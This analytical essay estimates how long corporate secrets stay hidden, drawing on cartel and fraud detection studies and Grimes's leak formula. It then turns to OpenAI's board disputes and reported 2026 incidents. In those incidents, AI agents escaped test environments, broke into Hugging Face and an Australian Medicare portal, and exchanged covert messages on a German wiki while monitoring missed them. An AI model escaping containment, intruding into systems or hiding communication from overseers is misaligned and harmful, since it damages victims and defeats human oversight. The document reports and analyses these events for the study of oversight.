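In the earlier example of a hundred companies that began hiding something on the same day, the exposed cases looked short because the observer stopped watching after five years. Watching for decades would avoid that mistake, but it wouldn't remove the distortion caused by differences between secrets.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, examined this problem for cartels, groups of competing companies that secretly agree on prices. In their model, a cartel may collapse by itself, for example because a member undercuts the others, or the authorities may discover it. If all cartels face the same risks every year, and new ones have been forming at a steady rate for a long time, discovered cartels last as long on average as all cartels do. Discovery shortens a cartel's life, but it happens at random, so the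 discovered cartels are typical of the rest.

Real secrets differ in how likely they are to be discovered. Suppose that half have a 27% chance of discovery each year and the other half only 3%, and that each year one in ten of either kind ends without ever being discovered. The secrets last 5.4 years on average, but those that are discovered last only 4.1 years on average, because about three quarters of them are the easily discovered kind.

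The error can also go the other way, because a cartel that falls apart within months usually ends before anyone notices it, so the discovered cartels include too many durable ones. Harrington and Wei tried many combinations of risks and found that the average duration of discovered cartels was usually within 20% of the true average, though in the worst case it was about a third too high. They assumed accurate starting dates, which the records often lack. Authorities tend to date a cartel from the earliest evidence they have, or from a date they negotiated with the defendants, so it may have begun earlier.

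### The yearly chance of catching a cartel

*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates that the American federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given conspiracy in a given year, the figure that most later writers quote. The estimate is based on how long the conspiracies behind 184 American convictions from 1961 to 1988 had lasted. If the same share of cartels ends every year, the average duration is one divided by that share, so an average of six or seven years implies a rate of about 15%.

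People who cited the estimate later often left out the words "at most". Harrington and Wei point out that durations show only how often cartels end, whether by collapse or by discovery. A rate of 15% is equally consistent with the authorities eventually catching almost every cartel and with almost all cartels collapsing unnoticed. A brief to an American appeals court nevertheless cited such studies as evidence that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington admits that he once misread the 15% as the chance of being caught.

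Harrington and Wei's own estimate, which allows for differences between cartels, is that 17% end each year for either reason. They also cite estimates of about 13% for cartels that the European Commission convicted and 24% for cartels in developing countries. *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities* (Merino Troncoso, 2020) again estimated about 15%, for cartels discovered between 2011 and 2016. These studies all start from the durations of discovered cartels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

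In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that a stronger policy of amnesty for members who confess had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, whereas high real interest rates made a breakup more likely. Perhaps the policy discouraged less stable cartels from forming, which would leave the more stable ones in the later data.

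A cartel is also an imperfect comparison for a secret inside one company. Its members are rivals who are always tempted to cheat one another, and its customers may complain about prices. A company hiding something from its own board may have neither problem, so the 15% rate is more likely to be too high than too low for a well-hidden internal project. But nobody has measured the rate for such projects.

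### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

To estimate how many secrets are never discovered, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, created one. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001, and all of them had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts. Reporters, investors and short sellers were also searching these companies for another fraud like Enron's.

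*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 of these former clients with 2,404 large companies that had other auditors. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have foreseen Andersen's fall, so it cannot have affected whether they cheated.

Suppose 9% of Andersen's former clients were caught cheating, compared with 3% of other companies. If cheating was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny uncovered all of it among Andersen's clients, then ordinary scrutiny uncovered one fraud in three. The economists calculated this ratio for four kinds of misconduct.

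| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Share that ordinary scrutiny uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that auditors helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, without clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Alleged securities fraud in shareholder suits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 59 | 52% |

They trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but may never hear of, say, price-fixing. Pooling those rows gives their best estimate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came out. Dividing that by a third gives their estimate that 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it came out.

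The ratio depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested this assumption, which sounds doubtful given Enron, by comparing the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000. They found no sign of more fraud among Andersen's clients. Because other researchers had found more manipulation of profits at clients of Andersen's Houston office, they repeated the comparison for Texas alone and got the same result.

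They also assumed that the new scrutiny found all the fraud, which is certainly too strong. By one estimate, a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept their audit partner, who moved with them. If some fraud at these companies stayed hidden, ordinary scrutiny detects less than a third of fraud. The general alarm after Enron also made the estimate of a third too high, because it raised detection at the companies used for comparison.

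It is less clear whether the undetected two thirds stayed hidden for good or came out later. If the scrutiny had only exposed frauds at Andersen's former clients sooner, those companies should have had fewer exposures than others in the next few years. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference from 2004 to 2006, and concluded that the scrutiny had uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But Andersen's former clients corrected their accounts slightly less often in that period, so some of the frauds might have come out later without the scrutiny.

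The 33% covers a 25-month window. If exposures were spread evenly over that window, 33% would correspond to about 18% a year, with a confidence interval of 12% to 25%. Dyck and colleagues do not make this conversion, which wrongly assumes that every fraud is equally easy to find. Still, it puts the yearly rate of exposure for accounting fraud at large listed companies in the same range as the rate for cartels, using a method that doesn't rely on durations.

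### What a detection rate implies

At a detection rate of 15% a year, many secrets last a long time. After one year 85% are still hidden, and after five years about 44% are (0.85^5). Half last longer than four years and three months. About 22% last as long as Volkswagen's did, so at this rate that case was long but not extraordinary.

| Chance of exposure per year | Same chance per month | Still hidden after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
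|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 10% | 0.001% | almost none |

Catching 90% of secrets within twelve months would require a detection rate of about 17.5% a month, thirteen times the monthly rate for cartels. The median fraud in the fraud examiners' survey lasted twelve months, which corresponds to the row for 50%, but those frauds were mostly thefts that the employer wanted to find.

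These figures are based on the assumption that every secret has the same constant chance of being discovered each year. If half the secrets have a 27% chance and half have a 3% chance, the average is 15% at the start. But the easily found secrets are soon discovered, and after ten years 39% of the total remain hidden, compared with 20% if every secret had a 15% chance. Using an average rate therefore underestimates how many secrets last a very long time, and those that last are mostly the ones that were hard to find from the start.

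The risk that a single secret will be exposed can also change over time. Volkswagen's risk rose when the failures of 2012 brought more managers into the secret, and Olympus's rose when it began its overpriced acquisitions.

### A formula for leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) proposes a formula that, unlike these rates, depends on how many people know the secret. Grimes wanted to show that certain popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require an implausible number of people to keep quiet.

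Call the number of people who know the secret *N*, and the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year *p*. The chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that somebody leaks. Grimes treats that chance as a constant yearly rate, so the probability *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is:

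*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Estimating *p* is the difficult part. Grimes based his estimate on three American secrets that insiders had exposed, and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Resulting *p*, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
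| Tuskegee, a study that left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He chose the lowest value, about four in a million, to favor the conspiracy theories as much as possible. With 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, the chance that a faked moon landing would have been exposed passes 95% after 3.68 years. Popular accounts sometimes leave out the 95%. The Correspondent, for example, reported that the secret would have come out after 3.68 years.

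People also misread Grimes's limit of 2,521 people for a secret that has to last five years. (A table in the same article gives 2,531, but the formula yields 2,521.) The limit is the largest number of people who could know a secret if its chance of exposure within five years is to stay at or below 5%. On his assumptions, a group of that size would keep the secret for about 97 years on average.

The formula gives absurdly long lifetimes for smaller groups, averaging nearly 2,500 years for a secret with a hundred insiders. Volkswagen's secret, which dozens of people understood, lasted a little over nine years. Even the highest of Grimes's three values, from the FBI laboratory, would give a secret shared by a hundred people an average lifetime of about 41 years.

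One exposed case can't refute an average, but the calibration explains most of the gap. Grimes made *p* as small as he could, which was cautious for arguing that huge conspiracies would fail. Using the same value to predict how long a small group will keep quiet makes the most optimistic assumption possible for the group. As Grimes states, the formula also leaves out exposure by outsiders, who supplied the evidence against Volkswagen.

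### The correction

Grimes also tried to model secrets whose keepers gradually die. He put the current number of survivors into the formula as if it had been the same from the start. His curves therefore rose for some years and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls this a very basic calculus error and blames the journal's reviewers for missing it. Statistically minded readers also complained in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016).

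*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, replaced the multiplication by *t* with an integral, which adds up the risk in each year for the number of people then alive. The corrected curves never fall. One published figure changed. For a one-off secret whose keepers are 40 years old on average, the number of people at which the chance of exposure within ten years reaches 5% rose from around 650 to about 1,328. The results for the moon landing and the other theories did not change, because Grimes had calculated them for groups of constant size. The limit of 2,521 also stayed the same.

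Grimes's corrected formula has another oddity. It uses the chance that somebody leaks in a year as the yearly rate, and that chance can never exceed one. The formula therefore cannot reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, even if the whole world knows the secret. His results for the largest groups, between about three and four years, mostly reflect this three-year minimum.

### Hagen's critique and other replies

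In the most thorough criticism, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Hagen (2022) objects that three exposed cases cannot show how often secrets come out, because nobody knows how many never did. Grimes had conceded that this might bias his estimate of *p* upwards, but thought his other choices more than made up for it. He is probably right that the net effect is to make *p* too low, since he counted every employee of the National Security Agency as someone who knew about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be a hundred times higher.

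Hagen argues that the size of an institution is almost no guide to how many of its staff know a particular secret. He thinks perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed a faked moon landing, not the 411,000 Grimes assumed. With 300 people, the secret would last about 800 years on average by Grimes's formula, so the case against a hoax would need other evidence. Hagen points out in a note that astronomers in the Soviet Union and elsewhere tracked the flight, and that some of them would have had a strong interest in exposing a hoax.

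Hagen also discusses a point made by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed the three secrets had not been conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, had taken no part in the misconduct he reported at the FBI laboratory. Hagen accepts that they were at least insiders at the institutions. Grimes therefore measured something closer to the chance that a colleague discovers and reports a secret than to the chance that a participant confesses.

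The Tuskegee study began in 1932 and became public in 1972, but Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became available, on the grounds that the study had been ethical until then. Hagen rejects this because the doctors had deceived the men about their illness from the start. Counting all 40 years lowers *p* for Tuskegee to about 2.6 in a million, which would be the lowest of the three values and would raise the five-year limit from 2,521 people to about 3,950.

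Hagen calls the same case a simple proof that Grimes is wrong. He argues that if up to 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, nobody can dismiss a conspiracy theory of similar size and age. This goes too far, because one example shows that such secrecy is possible, not that it is likely. The example is also consistent with Grimes's formula, which gives a secret shared by 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years. It does contradict his summary of his results, in which he writes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". His own numbers give a secret shared by 1,000 people only a 4% chance of exposure in ten years.

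Hagen's best objection is that a single leak may not be enough to expose a secret. Grimes assumes that it is, and kept that assumption in a later article, Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Some of Hagen's counterexamples are confessions that may be false, in disputed cases such as the Kennedy assassination. But others come from the cases that Grimes used. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but his allegation had little effect. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who worked for the agency, raised similar concerns before Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

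At Tuskegee, Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the study before he succeeded. A group that included another Public Health Service employee sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Whitehurst lost his job and waited ten years for vindication. The durations in Grimes's table therefore measure the time until somebody spoke with enough proof to someone willing to act, not the time until somebody first spoke.

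Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, is more sympathetic to the general idea but finds that arguments of this kind work only against large groups, however well *p* is estimated. They cannot rule out a small group that completes its plan without needing anyone else. Robbins made the same criticism of the data, which include no conspiracy of ten or twenty people.

### Outsiders, shared silence and disbelief

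Grimes is right that a larger group is more likely to be exposed if everything else is equal, and Hagen accepts this. But other factors can easily matter more than the number of insiders.

People in the same company do not decide independently whether to speak, because they have the same boss, fear the same lawyers and may share the same guilt. Suppose a hundred insiders each have a 1% chance of exposing a secret in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 63%. If they belong to ten teams whose members always speak or stay silent together, the chance is under 10%. The same dependence can speed up exposure once one person has talked, since others then have less to lose. At Theranos, several former employees were prepared to confirm one another's accounts to the same reporter.

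The chance is lower still if reports are disbelieved or ignored. If only one report in five reaches somebody who believes it and acts on it, the ten teams together have a 2% chance of ending the secret in a year. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections within months, which should have ended the secret under Grimes's assumption. Their managers believed them but did not want to act.

The chance that outsiders discover a secret hardly depends on how many insiders know it. If outsiders have a 10% chance of uncovering the same secret each year, the total yearly chance of exposure rises from 2% to about 12%. Halving the number of insiders would then make little difference to how long the secret lasts, while leaving outsiders nothing to measure could make it last several times as long, as may have happened with Daihatsu's crash tests.

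## What boards and staff of AI companies were not told

The yearly rates of exposure estimated for cartels and accounting fraud come from older industries. There is much less direct evidence about AI companies, and most of it concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its former directors have testified about what they were told. In 2026, its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into other organisations' systems. Some of the evidence shows leaders keeping facts from people entitled to them, some shows leaders who didn't know the facts themselves, and some shows ordinary commercial secrecy about unannounced products.

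### What OpenAI's former directors said

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the company that built ChatGPT. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Helen Toner and other directors left the board.

Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, where she accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors had learned about on Twitter. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with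 no financial interest in the company. It also quotes her as saying that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The company's first reply did not address any of these examples. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*. He pointed to an outside review that had concluded the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. Taylor and a fellow director, Larry Summers, then wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a reason for not consulting the board, but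 it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody consulted it. OpenAI had told Axios earlier that year that it put the fund in Altman's name temporarily, to get started quickly.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for the new directors. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but his conduct did not require his removal. This is compatible with most of what Toner said. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes him, even if it has not found a specific danger in a product.

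The review's independence is also questionable. NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, reports that Altman sent Microsoft's chief executive a message proposing the new board and suggesting that Taylor handle the company's investigation. If the message is genuine, Altman helped choose who would oversee the investigation into him.

### The same claims under oath

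Toner repeated the ChatGPT claim in a sworn deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live from the courtroom, report that Toner said she had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she had concluded that Altman did not want to help it oversee him.

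Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without any communication to the board. She had good reason to help Musk, since she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Some of her answers in court also differed from those in her earlier deposition. But Toner had told the same story two years before, and OpenAI had responded by trying to excuse the silence, not deny it. The claim that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board is therefore about as well established as it can be without a court finding.

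Testimony about Altman's general honesty is harder to weigh. A third former director, Natasha McCauley, said in a recorded deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and was at times deceptive with her. She now runs a competing company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board to justify dismissing him, so she was not an obvious ally of the directors. Altman, asked on the stand whether he was completely trustworthy, answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

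The claims about safety reviews matter more than those about the launch of ChatGPT, but the evidence is weaker. According to NDTV's summary of a magazine article, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, a later model. Toner checked and found that the panel had never approved the most controversial ones. Altman also reportedly did not tell the board that Microsoft had released an early version in India before completing a safety review. These are press reports, although the magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Musk's lawyer made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a successor, while questioning an expert on nonprofit governance. The expert assumed the lawyer's account was true when he answered, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

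If the report about GPT-4 is right, Toner, unlike the Theranos directors, checked a reassuring statement instead of relying on the chief executive, and that single check showed that the statement was wrong.

The board also had an informant in Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and himself a director. Toner testified that the dismissal began when he came to her with serious concerns. He had collected about 70 pages of messages and personnel documents, and he sent them to directors as disappearing messages, which suggests that he feared discovery. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, who left to co-found the rival Anthropic, had also compiled memos.

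Even so, the OpenAI directors who acted on the information lost the dispute. They removed the chief executive without explaining their reasons to the staff, who sided with him. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the dismissal and that she did not trust the process behind the dismissal. At Theranos, by Carreyrou's account, the directors also decided to remove the chief executive but then backed down.

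OpenAI's old board had worried about how little it knew of Altman's investments, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, and the new board promised to fix this. Mint reports that he later asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. OpenAI evidently knew about that stake, since Zilis had raised concerns about a possible Helion deal while she was a director. The Helion stake is therefore closer to Enron's openly approved partnerships than to a secret.

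### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

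Altman admitted that the provision existed, called it embarrassing and said he had not known about it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature shows that he was given the information a year earlier, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because he may not have read what he signed. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

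OpenAI's agreement bound everyone who signed it, so the company did not have to threaten former employees one by one, as Theranos's lawyers did, or know what a particular person might reveal. Current employees could not learn about the agreement from former colleagues who had signed it, and outsiders could not tell whether those former employees had nothing to report or had promised not to report it. The arrangement ended because one person gave up the money, or was prepared to, and a reporter obtained the papers.

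Newer claims about pressure on staff are unproven. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for sharing confidential information, according to the German report *Vertrauliche Informationen verraten* (2026). Any company may dismiss people for leaking its trade secrets, but these dismissals came soon after the public alarm over OpenAI's agents, and colleagues with a safety concern may have taken them as a warning, whatever the three had shared.

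### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how quickly a developer notices what is happening on its own computers than of what its board and staff are told. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

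Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

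OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating, and Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI did not realise until then that the two companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to trace it to its own agents, and it told the public the next day, 21 July.

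Unusually, an outsider noticed the attack before OpenAI did, because it was the victim and so had reason to look. At Volkswagen and Enron, insiders understood the problem long before outsiders had any evidence. The people running OpenAI's tests were not hiding the attack from the company's leaders, because they did not know about it either, even though, according to California's lawsuit, about 700 agents took part.

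OpenAI may have had a warning 23 days before it understood what had happened. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarises the lawsuit's allegation that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, when agents were searching for weaknesses in their environment. Staff reportedly took the search for part of the test, which was meant to measure such skills, and let it continue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference matters a great deal for judging the company, and the state has not yet had to prove either. According to KPBS, OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

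Outside investigators could not settle what OpenAI knew in June. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They state that, apart from the removals noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their scope, like that of Enron's lawyers, who agreed not to re-examine the auditor's work, left out much of what an outsider would want to know.

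The directors, at least, heard about this incident quickly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that by 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson had said the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

### Incidents that OpenAI knew about and did not announce

From May, OpenAI's agents had also exchanged messages on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, making more than 15,000 edits. The first person known to have noticed was a moderator of the site, who began deleting the pages in June, apparently without knowing who was behind them. In late August two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages while searching the open web for signs of stray agents. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that no monitoring system had led them there.

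On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had misused a German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair, according to *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. If "weeks" is accurate, they probably already knew when METR's investigators published their findings on 26 August.

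*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports the more serious claim, by unnamed employees, that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's published denial, quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which leaves open what executives outside the legal team may have said. The company also argued that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

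Whether this was strictly concealment depends on who was entitled to know. No American law required OpenAI to tell the public, but European law requires developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. Congressman Pat Ryan complained that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had refused to answer. Someone who is refused an answer at least knows that they were not told, unlike the FTC, to which Uber gave false answers. It is not clear from public accounts whether anyone told OpenAI's directors about the wiki before September.

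News of a case in Australia took longer to reach those affected. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

| OpenAI incident | Began | OpenAI knew | OpenAI disclosed it | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
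| German wiki | May | Probably August | 5 September, after Reuters | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, to the government | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Escape during a training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack faster than the other two summer incidents, but Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police. OpenAI could hardly have kept its part in the attack quiet for long once Hugging Face knew. The September escape came after OpenAI had promised to disclose more and had published six further incidents under a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Outside attention probably explains part of the improvement in disclosure, but four incidents are too few to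 separate its effect from that of better monitoring.

These four are not the full record. The attorney general says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, only 27 of these incidents were public. This account of the admission comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and nobody has published the list of incidents, so some may have been trivial. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI had told dozens of the affected organisations, though most of those cases had stayed out of the news. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified.

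He has a point about the other developers. Google confirmed a May incident in September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Meta has reported similar behaviour. The delays at Google and Anthropic were roughly three to four months, about as long as OpenAI's delay over the wiki. OpenAI's record looks worse partly because reporters, researchers and a state prosecutor have examined it more closely.

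### Models that companies keep to themselves

Developers also keep quiet about their models for ordinary reasons. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that every major model spends months inside the company before its release, while staff test and refine it. They give the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the problems of a leading mathematics competition in the summer of 2025, months before the company planned to release it. Some models are never meant for customers, such as the in-house coding assistant that Google's engineers use, which is trained on the company's own data.

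Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors don't have it. The same incentive would apply to a project hidden from the board. An unreleased model differs from such a project because the board can approve it, hundreds of employees can work on it, and the company can even boast about its results, as OpenAI did with the mathematics model. The company keeps information only from customers and competitors, who have no right to it.

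Staff may also learn of a company's plans late for ordinary reasons. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that OpenAI employees often found out about Altman's ideas from his social media posts, when the public did. Some of them worked out how to build what he had announced in a private chat jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality". This was careless management, but it was the opposite of a secret project, because the public knew about the products before the engineers had built them.

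Commercial secrecy makes real concealment easier to explain away. An employee who comes across a model that nobody will discuss has probably found an unreleased product. They would need to know what the directors had been told before suspecting anything else, and few employees see board papers.

### No documented project hidden from a developer's board

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI developer's leaders hiding the training or use of a frontier model from their own board. No court has found one, and no company has admitted one. The former OpenAI directors had every reason to mention such a project, but have not alleged one. They complained that they heard late about a product launch and received wrong information about safety reviews of models they knew existed. The reported release in India comes closest, but it involved hiding how Microsoft had released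 a model, not the model's existence.

This absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because companies have only recently been able to get much useful research out of a model in-house, and such a secret has had little time to come out. If leaders at some company had started a secret project at the end of 2024, and its chance of exposure was 15% a year, as for cartels, it would have a 72% chance of still being hidden two years later.

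The evidence from OpenAI is mixed on how hard it would be to keep an AI project secret there. Much of the company's code was in a single shared store, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. Staff had warned executives and the board for years that such wide access made spying and theft easier, but it also gives many employees a chance to notice a project that nobody has told them about. OpenAI replied that it already keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. This is a sensible protection against theft, but a company would need the same restrictions to hide a project from its staff.

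## What the corporate record implies for detecting a secret frontier AI project

One could argue by analogy with these cases that no developer could hide a frontier AI project from its own board for long. That argument depends on five premises: the project must need many people, some of them must understand it, some of those who understand it must object, one of their objections must reach somebody able to act, and all of this must happen in time.

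The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each were 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be about a third (0.8^5). The 80% is invented, but the example shows that someone can find every premise plausible and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

### Testing the premises

A secret AI project would need more people to train a model than to use an existing one. FTX's secret needed only four executives, and Olympus's only a few at a time, because moving money takes little labour. Training a frontier model is closer to Volkswagen's case, which took dozens of engineers and a supplier because the company had to build something that worked. But secretly using a model the company had already trained would take little more than access to it and the computing power to run it, so it could involve as few people as at FTX.

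It is much less certain that the people involved would understand what they were part of, and this is the weakest of the five premises. An engineer at Volkswagen could recognise the deception by reading the software, which had no purpose except to cheat a test. The code for a secret training run would look like the code for any other, so an engineer could not tell from the code that the directors didn't know about the run. At Uber, Sullivan's team misled engineers about the breach, and he misled some of his own staff about who knew of it. The leaders of an AI company could just as easily tell staff, falsely, that the board had approved a project.

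People who understand a deception often object quickly. The first recorded objection came within a month at Volkswagen, within two months at Enron, and before the false agreements went out at Uber. At FTX and Olympus, where very few people knew of the deception, years passed before the first known objection.

Staff at AI companies may be more willing to object than most employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about advanced AI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Thirteen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, but one person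 with the right information might be enough to expose a secret project.

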